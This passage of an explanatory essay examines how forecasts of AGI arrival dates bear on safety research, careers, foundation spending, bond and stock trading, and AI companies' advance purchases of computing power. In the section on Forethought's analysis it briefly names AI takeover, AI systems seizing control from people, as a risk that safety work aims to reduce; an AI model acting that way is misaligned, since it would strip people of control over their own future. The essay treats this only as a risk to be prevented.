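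Campaigners still mostly ask for a pause without reference to a date. In September 2026, dozens of protesters marched to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic and called for a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules exist, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Because the length of the pause would depend on those conditions, the demand makes sense whether AGI is two years away or twenty.

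But building enough support to win a pause takes time. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the international group PauseAI argues that it can organise people fast enough for a wide range of plausible arrival dates, which implies that some dates would be too early. When it wrote this in 2026, its largest protest had drawn 300 people.

### Which choices depend on the date

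A change in the chance of very early arrival usually matters more than a modest change in the median. Most people in the field can continue as before if the median moves from 15 years to 6. But if the chance that AI automates its own research within three years rises from 20% to 50%, many projects that take four years to become useful are no longer worth starting.

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares arrival in 2027, 2035 and 2045, and gives further examples of work that suits some dates better than others. Outreach to school pupils is worth much more if AGI arrives in 2035 than in 2027. So is support for candidates for state office, who need years to reach more powerful positions.

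| Choice | How the date affects it |
|---|---|
| Auditing AI companies | Worth doing on any plausible date, but an early date leaves time for fewer companies and risks |
| Foundational alignment research | Changes if AGI is likely within about 18 months |
| Training new researchers | Changes if AGI is likely within about five years |
| Campaigning for a pause | Changes if there is too little time to build support, or if campaigning early does harm |
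| Outreach to school pupils, support for junior politicians | Much more valuable on later dates |
| Projects costing billions | Changes whenever the forecast crosses the break-even probability |
| Technology that takes 30 years | Loses over half its value if the median is 20 years |

Actions that hardly depend on the date tend to be useful soon after they start, or cheap compared with what they might achieve. Actions that depend more on the date either take a long time to produce results or cost so much that donors have to give up something else.

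### Spreading work across dates

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people should plan around a wide distribution of arrival dates for AGI and stop trying to settle whether it will come early or late. In early 2026 his median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

With a distribution this wide, slow projects lose less value than people expect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to write it, publish it and find readers. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of its value, though he had once thought there was no longer time to write another. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time once they allow for AI.

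Slow projects can also grow. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give more to effective charities, and more than 10,000 have since joined. If he had cared only about the next three years, he might have done better just to give his own money.

He points out that a late arrival would also happen in a different world. By 2035, other companies may lead the industry, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may have strong views about AI. A plan built around the people now in charge would lose much of its value. He therefore advises people preparing for later dates to spend less time on daily AI news and take more interest in ideas that are politically impossible today.

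One person usually has to choose a single project, but a whole field can divide its work between early and late dates. It has good reason to, because the hundredth researcher planning for 2028 probably adds less than the first planning for 2040. Ord thinks governments and universities should do much more to prepare for early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk do too little work that takes five years or more to produce results.

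Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees about what most people should work on and favors work aimed at early dates. He puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thinks that work aimed at early dates is usually still useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AGI comes early. His other main reason is that the same effort achieves more if AGI comes early.

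### Weighting the years

Leverage is how much one unit of effort changes the outcome if the technology arrives in a given period. There are two common arguments that leverage is higher if AGI arrives soon. One is that few people will have worked on the risks by then, so each of them matters more. The other is that they can aim their work better, because they already know which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to be involved.

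Leverage can reverse a decision even when the forecast stays the same. Suppose a book would do three times as much good as a quicker project, but only if it came out before transformative AI. If the quicker project does the same good whenever AI arrives, the book is the better choice unless its chance of coming out too late exceeds two thirds. But if the quicker project does three times its usual good when AI arrives before the book, that threshold falls to 40%. Ord's one in five is below 40%, so he should write the book. Greenblatt's 50% is above it, which would favour the quicker project, although his figure refers to an earlier milestone than Ord's.

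A worked example from 2026 applies this to a career decision. Somebody who wants to work on AI policy can begin a two-year master's degree in January 2027 or go straight into a junior job. The degree would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. After that, it would make no difference, because employers would care more about the rest of their career.

If they plan around a median date at the end of 2033, the two options tie. Without the degree, they work for seven years before transformative AI. With it, they work for five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven years without it.

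It is better to ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen than when a particular milestone will arrive, since some of those decisions will come before the milestone and some after. Greenblatt has endorsed a rough split of their importance: 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% later. If, for example, leverage is 3 in the first period, 1 in the next two and 1/3 in the last, each period's weighted share is its importance times its leverage, divided by the sum of those products, 103.3.

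| Period | Importance (%) | Leverage | Importance × leverage | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45.0 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25.0 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20.0 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

A person who takes the degree gives up all their influence in the first period, worth 45 points, and gains 40% of the 45 points in the next two periods combined, or 18 points. On these weights, the job is therefore the better choice. The degree would have to double their effectiveness to be worth taking.

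If leverage is the same in every period, the degree loses them only 15 points and still gains them 18, so they should take it. The loss equals the gain when early leverage is 1.2 (18 divided by 15), and above that they should not take the degree. The figures for the years after 2036 don't affect the choice, because the degree makes no difference by then.

The forecast has less influence than the guess about leverage. Suppose some of the importance moves between the first period and the next two, while 40% stays after 2036:

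| Importance before 2029 | Take the job if early leverage is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 2.0 |
| 15% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 0.8 |

At a leverage of 3, a forecaster who puts the early share at 10% and one who puts it at 20% would both recommend the job. The degree would become worthwhile only if the share fell below about 7%. If leverage is equal in every period, the two forecasters would disagree.

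The evidence for a leverage of 3 is weak. It comes from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and the person who adapted those answers for the example warned that they might be completely wrong. Anyone facing this choice should therefore put more effort into estimating how much they could achieve in a junior job before 2029 than into comparing AGI forecasts.

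### When later dates have more leverage

Forethought disputes the assumption that work aimed at early dates always has more leverage. It distinguishes two kinds of work. One reduces the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The other improves the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

The value of the first kind is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Researchers might be able to reduce the risk more if AGI arrives in 2027, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. But the reduction is worth less if the future is likely to go badly for other reasons.

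Two contributors to the note each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding four other failures: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes such as war, leaders with bad values, and a breakdown in how people reflect on their values or bargain over them.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | First contributor's estimate | Second contributor's estimate |
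|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(The first contributor's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but this leaves the order unchanged.)

Both rank 2035 highest. If AI research becomes automated by 2027, they expect a sudden change that makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They think China is much more likely to lead by 2045, and that extreme concentration of power is more likely if it does. If the two dates are equally likely, then on their estimates, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if the reduction there would be about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

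These numbers are uncertain. One contributor's estimates are several times the other's, and Forethought acknowledges that on a different day it might have ranked 2027 first. The method is more useful than the ranking, because a leverage estimate based only on the reduction in risk omits half of the calculation.

For the second kind of work, Forethought tentatively favours scenarios in which AGI is ten or more years away. Efforts to prevent coups or improve public debate achieve something only if there is no AI takeover. Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if AGI arrives later, because society will have had more time to prepare and progress at the critical point will probably be slower. Forethought is unsure whether a later arrival would let these efforts achieve more or less, so it relies mainly on the lower chance of a takeover.

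For work to prevent takeover, Forethought favours planning around dates two to ten years away, with different advice for labour and money within that range. Experienced researchers and policy specialists can start immediately. If AGI is two years away, the field will have few of them and no time to train many more, so their work is especially valuable in that case. Forethought therefore advises them to concentrate on the early end of the range.

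A donor in the same two years may struggle to spend the money well. Forethought doubts that the field could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars that quickly, since new organisations need time to find staff and learn the work. By 2035, the field could have built those organisations. Donors might also be able to pay for AI systems that do human-level research and that people can still control. Once a system can do a job, a donor can run many copies of it without recruiting or training anyone.

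Donors can also invest what they don't spend. The effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, funds much of the work on AI risk. Forethought reports that the community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. If its resources kept growing at that pace from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035, they would end up two to six times as large. But governments and other donors would probably also be spending more by then, so each dollar might achieve less.

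The master's degree example uses the same leverage figures whatever the person plans to work on. But on Forethought's analysis, someone who wants to work on preventing coups might have an early leverage of 1 or less, in which case they should take the degree.

### How fast a funder should spend

A funder can divide its money between dates more easily than a person can divide a career. Suppose a foundation plans for two possibilities, early arrival and late arrival. Money that it spends now helps only if AGI arrives early, and money that it saves helps only if AGI arrives late. Suppose also that each doubling of spending does the same amount of additional good, so the first million matters much more than the tenth. If *p* is the chance of early arrival and *L* is the leverage of early spending compared with late spending, the best share to spend now is

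pL / (pL + 1 − p)

| Chance of early arrival | Early leverage 1/3 | Early leverage 1 | Early leverage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The left column fits a foundation that finds it hard to spend money well at short notice, and the right column fits one that already knows of excellent projects with no other funder. In every column, the foundation should spend considerably more now if the chance of early arrival rises from 20% to 50%. Unlike the person choosing a degree, it has no single threshold at which its decision changes, so even a small revision to the forecast should alter its current spending somewhat.

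The formula omits the foundation's investment returns because, under this assumption, doubling a saved fund does the same additional good whatever its starting size. If the benefits of extra spending fall off more slowly, high returns are a reason to save more. Some spending also helps on both dates, since a researcher the foundation trains in 2027 may still be working in 2035. This is a reason to spend more now than the amount in the table.

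Clear public examples of funders changing their spending because of a forecast are scarce. In 2022, Brundage said he would reconsider his view if shown several historical cases of people sensibly changing their plans in response to forecasts. He later changed his own priorities, but this is only a partial example because he was responding to new AI models as well as to predictions.

A foundation with few good options for early spending can try to create some. It could hire grantmakers and ask researchers to draft plans for projects that it would fund only if AGI began to look close. If this raised its early leverage from 1/3 to 1 and the chance of early arrival were 50%, it should spend half its money now instead of a quarter.

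## Investors: trading on an arrival date

A foundation that saves for a late arrival has to invest its money in the meantime, and it may be able to profit from an unusual view of when AGI will arrive. The fund manager who read Hassabis's estimate may be able to do the same. If she expects AGI sooner than other investors do, she can buy shares in companies that make chips, run data centres or generate electricity, or buy call options, which give her the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. She can also bet against firms that she expects AI to ruin, or borrow for thirty years at today's interest rate. If she expects AGI later than other investors do, she can take the other side of each trade.

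### When an unusual forecast pays

Suppose a contract pays $100 in 2031 if AGI has arrived by then. Most investors put the chance at 20%, so the contract costs $20, ignoring interest. A fund manager puts it at 50% and buys the contract. If she is right about the chance, she gains $30 on average, and if the others are right, she gains nothing on average. She would also gain nothing on average if everybody agreed with her, because the contract would then cost $50.

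She also has to consider what the $100 will be worth to her. After AGI, a government might tax away the profits, everyone might be so rich that she hardly notices the money, or AI might have killed her. If she thinks the money would be useless in half the cases where AGI arrives, the contract is worth only $25 to her, and her average gain falls from $30 to $5. Other investors may have discounted the payout for the same reasons, so a low price doesn't prove that they doubt the date.

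An investor who buys shares based on a forecast of AGI doesn't have to wait for AGI to arrive. She can sell once other investors accept her forecast, but she doesn't know when they will. If the price then doubles, she earns 26% a year if they took three years to accept it. If they took nine, she earns 8% a year, which she might have earned without any forecast. A donor who wants to fund AI safety research needs to sell early, because profits that arrive along with AGI come too late to spend on preparing for it.

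She also has to be able to hold her position until other investors agree with her. Suppose she has $100, borrows another $300 and buys $400 of shares. If the shares fall by 25%, she has lost her entire $100, and her lenders will probably make her sell before that. If the shares then triple, the profit goes to whoever bought them from her. If she had borrowed nothing, she would still have $75 of shares and could wait.

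### Why riches or extinction might raise interest rates

Before trading, the manager needs to know whether prices already reflect her forecast. Share prices are a poor guide, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The company that builds AGI may not be listed on a stock exchange. AGI might also raise both companies' future profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount them, so they thought share prices could rise or fall. A reader replied, in the comments on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, that chipmakers' shares could still do better than the average investment. That would be enough for somebody choosing among shares, but the manager still couldn't infer from it what date other investors expect.

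The three economists proposed looking at the real interest rate, which is the rate minus inflation, because they expected it to rise whether AGI went well or badly. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and almost none if they expect to be dead. In both cases they lend less, so borrowers must offer a higher rate.

Their longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), starts from a standard equation:

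r = ρ + g/σ

*r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. *ρ* measures how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, including because they might die. *σ* measures how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries have had. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. Economists usually put *σ* between 0.2 and 2, and even at 2 the rate would be 16%. A 10% annual chance of extinction would raise *ρ*, and therefore the real rate, by roughly 10 percentage points.

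These are the rates if people are certain about what is coming, and the effect of a mere chance is much smaller. Suppose a bond pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years, and the real rate without AGI would be 2%. The bond costs $55 today. Now suppose there is some chance that AI will have killed its owner by then, or made her so rich that money hardly matters. (Ten years of 30% growth would multiply consumption by about 14, and with *σ* at 1 an extra dollar would then matter a fourteenth as much.) If the payment is worth nothing in those cases, the bond's price falls in proportion to their chance:

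| Chance of riches or extinction within 30 years | Price of the bond | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $55 | 2.0% |
| 20% | $44 | 2.8% |
| 40% | $33 | 3.8% |
| 50% | $28 | 4.4% |
| 76% | $13 | 7.0% |

Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 gave a 76% chance of his milestone by early 2037. Investors who agreed with him, and who expected the milestone to bring explosive growth or extinction, should demand an interest rate of about 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave roughly a 40% chance by 2050 for a milestone that might change growth much less, so their view is consistent with a rate below 4%. Interest rates are therefore a better test of whether investors are confident of early arrival than of whether they think it fairly likely. Halperin acknowledges a similar limit in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*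 (2026), where he said that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% instead of the present 2 or 3%.

The equation also assumes that people know how fast their consumption will grow. If they don't, they save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate. For example, someone who thinks AI will either double her salary or eliminate her job may save more. In the paper's version with uncertainty, the rate falls by half the variance of growth when *σ* is 1, so a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would lower it by 2 points.

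Chow and colleagues describe two other cases in which expected growth might not raise interest rates, though neither affects the argument about extinction. If people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, growth that enriches everybody equally gives no one a reason to save less. Or AI might create new things worth buying, such as cures for diseases, so that an extra dollar remains valuable to people who are already rich. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that economic growth can take different forms.

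### The evidence from past growth

Several earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues thought poor measurement largely explained these results. Economists usually estimate a real rate by subtracting expected inflation from an ordinary interest rate, and many had guessed expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on these bonds tended to precede higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

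Such bonds are too new to provide many separate 20-year periods, so the authors added surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. They subtracted the forecasters' ten-year inflation expectations from interest rates adjusted for the risk of government default, and found that real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth. To check that growth expectations were causing the higher rates, they also looked at shifts in expectations that followed new patents. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), a more recent study, reports that the June 2026 version of the earlier paper again finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth.

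This is good evidence about ordinary growth. But the data include no country where people expected growth of anything like 30% a year, or expected machines to do most of the work. An investor who relies on the relationship has to assume it holds under conditions nobody has observed.

### The bet on rising rates

In January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply for a long period, or sell long-term bonds short, which means selling borrowed bonds and hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Chow and colleagues estimated that such a mistake would leave at least $1 trillion to be made in the US government bond market alone.

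*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same argument to support late arrival, citing a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023. By 23 November 2026, the rate had risen to 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). A 30-year inflation-adjusted bond with a single payment at maturity would have lost about 30% of its real value between those dates, so a short seller would have profited, before interest and fees. If AI explained the entire rise, and investors had seen no chance of riches or extinction in 2023, the method in the table would now give about a 37% chance of one or the other.

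The rise has several other possible explanations, though. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reported in August that investors blamed heavy borrowing by AI companies as well as government deficits, strong growth and expected increases in central bank rates. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by then, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Their borrowing can push up interest rates even if lenders expect no great change in their own lives. Stephen Miran, a former Federal Reserve governor, instead attributed the rise almost entirely to higher growth forecasts, according to the Policy Center for the New South. The short seller would have made the same profit whichever explanation is correct.

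### What bonds do when a new model appears

To separate AI from these other influences, Andrews and Farboodi looked at the yields on US government bonds (the interest rates that bonds pay at their current price) around the dates when AI companies released major models. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If the simple argument is right, an impressive model should make investors expect riches or extinction sooner, and yields should rise.

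Yields fell after the release, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about 30 trading days. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a 20-year bond with a single final payment by about 2%. Inflation-adjusted yields fell too, so a change in expected inflation can't fully explain the drop.

The two economists then used Metaculus forecasts to identify which releases pointed to faster AI progress. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17. They changed less around the other 13, and those changes could have been due to chance.

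Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. In a window from 15 trading days before a date to 15 days after, yields seldom fell as much around random dates as around the actual releases. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of a result this extreme by chance was about 4% for all the releases and under 1% for the 17 that moved forecasts earlier. With a window twice as long, these probabilities rose to 13% and 4%. A different test, which kept the release dates and shifted the bond data in time, gave weaker results. The pattern remained statistically significant when the authors removed any one release, but not when they removed certain sets of two or three.

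There is a reasonable case that bond investors respond to AI news, but the direction of their response is hard to explain. In the simplest model, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points less growth or 3 points less risk. It would be odd for investors to respond to faster AI progress by expecting that much less growth or danger, and Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible.

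Other economists have proposed ways that good news about AI could lower yields while raising expected growth. One is that AI enriches people who own shares while threatening the wages of people who rely on safe bonds, so the second group saves more. In Caleb Maresca's model of this, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had modeled households competing for wealth before AI arrives and concluded that interest rates would rise.

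Another explanation is that the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy households, who save a larger share of their income and put some of it into bonds. A third is that faster growth would help the US government repay its debts, making its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for that in the price of insurance against a US default, which showed no clear pattern around the releases.

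None of these explanations accounts for yields not rising around the 13 disappointing releases. Those releases may not have been bad news overall. The average forecast on a separate Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, rose by 0.5 percentage points around those 13 and by 1.3 around the others. Bond investors may care more about how capable AI eventually becomes than about the exact date.

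Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) summed up an earlier version of the study as "No", because falling yields seemed to mean that investors expected less growth or less danger. The main result of the 2026 version is still that yields fall, but it concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously. The data can't show which explanation is right, so they can't show what date investors expect.

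Market movements around AI releases also leave the longer rise in interest rates unexplained. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail after temporary disturbances pass. Many estimates of it have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. But over the three-day periods around major AI releases until the end of 2025, each of their four estimates fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise. Investors may learn about AI gradually, between releases, in which case this method would miss much of the effect. The data also end before the increases of 2026.

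An accurate date therefore isn't enough for the fund manager to choose a trade, and two investors who agree on when AGI will arrive could take opposite sides. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that she should sell long-term bonds if she expects AGI early. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* suggests that AI may be good for bonds over the medium term, because worried people save more and government finances improve. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its argument is consistent with what happened around the releases.

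### A fund built on a forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in April 2024 and soon afterwards published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay which argued that AI would need enormous quantities of chips, electricity and data centres. Later that year he started a hedge fund of the same name with about $225 million and Carl Shulman as his partner, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026). Few people could invest in it, since the minimum was $25 million, and those who did had to leave their money in for two years, ForkLog reports. Locking up money this way can help a fund wait for others to accept its forecast, because its investors can't withdraw when prices fall.

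Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that the fund was managing $1.5 billion by October 2025. It returned 193% in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. In early July 2026, it had about $45 billion in assets, including borrowed money and stakes in private companies.

The fund's trades were more complicated than a simple bet on AI. Large investment managers in the United States must file a quarterly list of certain holdings, called a 13F. The fund's list for the end of March 2026 totaled $13.68 billion, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), but $8.46 billion of that was put options on AI chip companies, which gain value when the companies' shares fall. The $8.46 billion is the value of the shares that the options covered, which can be far more than the fund paid for the options. A 13F omits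 loans and private holdings, and it doesn't show what the options were for. The fund may have been protecting itself against a fall, or it may have expected other parts of the industry to do better than chipmakers.

In July, shares in AI hardware companies fell sharply. Aschenbrenner's fund had bought about four dollars of shares for every dollar of its own capital, so an average fall of 17% was enough to cause its loss of about 67% that month. Its investors couldn't withdraw their money, but its banks demanded more collateral. On 30 July the hedge fund Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares in a single block. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* reports that those shares rose by 20% or more the same day. *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (Singh, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner's fund was left with about $10 billion, mostly in private companies.

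The fund still made money over the year to September. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) calculates that £100 invested in January would have grown to £539 by the end of June, then fallen by 65% to about £189. An investor who relied on the same forecast but put in £100 at the end of June would have had £35 left and needed a 186% gain to recover.

The fund has since repaid its loans and bought more AI shares. Its latest 13F, filed on 16 November, lists nine positions worth about $1.58 billion at the end of September. All nine then fell, according to a CNBC analysis described in NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026). The largest shareholding, $441 million in the data centre company SharonAI, lost 58% of its value in October if the fund kept it. AI shares were weak partly because of worry about a slowdown in AI development, which comments by Amodei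 and Altman had encouraged in September. An investor who bets on an early date is also betting that AI company leaders, and the governments that regulate them, will not decide to delay it.

### Why the profit doesn't confirm the date

In his November letter to investors, Aschenbrenner stood by his forecast and blamed the July loss on how he had built the fund. According to Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*, he wrote that many of the fund's predictions had come true, but that it had also learned "how merciless the market is" when it was wrong. He now expects the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue to exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成* reports that he predicts "a civilization of alien geniuses" in 2028, unless governments ban AI.

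Nobody can check the 2028 prediction yet, and the fund's profits are only weak evidence for it. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028. She puts the chance that AI hardware shares will soar beforehand at 90% if it does and 60% if it doesn't, since companies may build many data centres either way. If the shares soar, she should raise her estimate only to about 27%. She should also allow for funds that made bold bets and failed, since she is less likely to have heard of them.

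The July loss is weak evidence in the other direction, because borrowing caused most of it. An investor with the same shares and no loans would have lost about 17% and could have held the shares for the rebound.

To profit from the boom in AI hardware, an investor had to foresee how much companies would spend on chips and electricity, and how other investors would value that spending. Somebody who expected AGI in 2045 but foresaw the data-centre construction of 2025 could have made the same profit on the same shares as somebody who expected AGI much sooner.

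## AI companies: ordering computing power years ahead

An AI company that wants more computing power in 2028 has to order much of it by 2027, and it usually still has to pay if it then decides that AGI is further off. Few other actors can lose as much from a forecast that is wrong by one year. The fund manager, for example, can sell her shares on the day she changes her mind about the date.

### How far ahead companies buy

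Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock market listing gives a similar figure, 12 to 18 months, for the capacity the company was using by mid-2026.

Power equipment can take longer. Early in 2026, makers of gas turbines for natural gas compressors had order backlogs of three to five years, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. Data centres that generate their own electricity buy turbines from some of the same makers.

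Shortages like this encourage companies to book further ahead. Anthropic has reserved $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that should become available between 2028 and 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The economists Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that Microsoft's signed leases on facilities it had not yet begun to use grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. The last of these leases start in Microsoft's 2031 financial year. Booked capacity can still arrive late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers had fallen behind.

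Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of obligations, mostly for computing, that run until 2045. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. According to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, an earlier version of the prospectus listed at least $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic had to pay whether or not it used the capacity.

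Anthropic's customers have made no such promise. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. At that pace, it would take in about $67 billion a year, slightly less than the next year's bill.

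### Amodei's calculation

Ma (2026) dates Patel's interview to 13 February. Amodei had said he expected, within one to three years, "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for vast numbers of AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic was not buying all the computing power it could get.

Amodei replied that he was fairly sure of the technology but less sure of the revenue. He said the trillions of dollars might start to arrive one or two years after such systems exist, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. A company pays for its data centres out of revenue, so it has to forecast when customers will pay, which may be years after AGI.

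He said Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold each year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion a year of computing power to start at the end of 2027, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

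His figures are enough to estimate the shortfall in the first year. The table assumes smooth growth and includes no costs except computing power.

| What happens | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 ($bn) | Revenue during 2028 ($bn) | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stops at $800 billion | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| Revenue grows fivefold a year | 250 | 620 | 380 |
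| Revenue grows tenfold a year, but a year late | 100 | 390 | 610 |

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in the autumn of 2026, according to thezvi, so it could not cover any of these shortfalls from savings.

The $800 billion case is less clearly ruinous than Amodei suggested. At tenfold annual growth, revenue would rise from $800 billion to $1 trillion in about five weeks, and a company growing that fast could probably borrow for five weeks. It would be ruined only if growth stalled. The one-year delay is much more dangerous, because Anthropic would have to ask lenders for $610 billion just after its forecast had failed.

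Anthropic's revenue since then shows how hard the forecast is. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was running at about $46 billion a year, roughly twice what steady tenfold annual growth would have produced by then. A company that had ordered the trillion dollars of computing power would have felt safe. But tenfold annual growth requires 78% a quarter, and in the third quarter revenue grew by 45%. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will be running at about $430 billion a year in the last quarter of 2027, which would pay less than half of the bill.

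Amodei said that Anthropic had bought enough computing power to benefit if growth was strong, but not enough if growth continued at tenfold a year. It was spending somewhat less than some competitors, and he suspected that a few of them had never calculated the risk.

Ordering too cautiously can leave a company unable to meet demand. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's prospectus describes demand that has consistently exceeded the company's computing power. This shortage also helps explain why its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026.

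Amodei expected something like this. He told Patel that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion for computing power, uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers and the other half for research, and makes a $50 billion profit. If customers want only $90 billion of service, serving them takes $30 billion of the computing power and the company loses $10 billion. But researchers then get $70 billion of computing power instead of $50 billion, so the company may end up with better models if it survives the loss.

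### Building too early and building too late

In a podcast interview in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. If superintelligence turned out to be possible in three years, a company that had planned for five would be out of position for what he considered the most important technology in history. Meta now plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald, about twice what it spent in 2025.

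Zuckerberg and Amodei need not disagree about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a company can order a data centre today and have it in two years, or order it in two years and have it in four. The centre costs $10 billion a year to run and pay off, and brings in $16 billion a year once there is enough demand. That demand will arrive in either two years or four.

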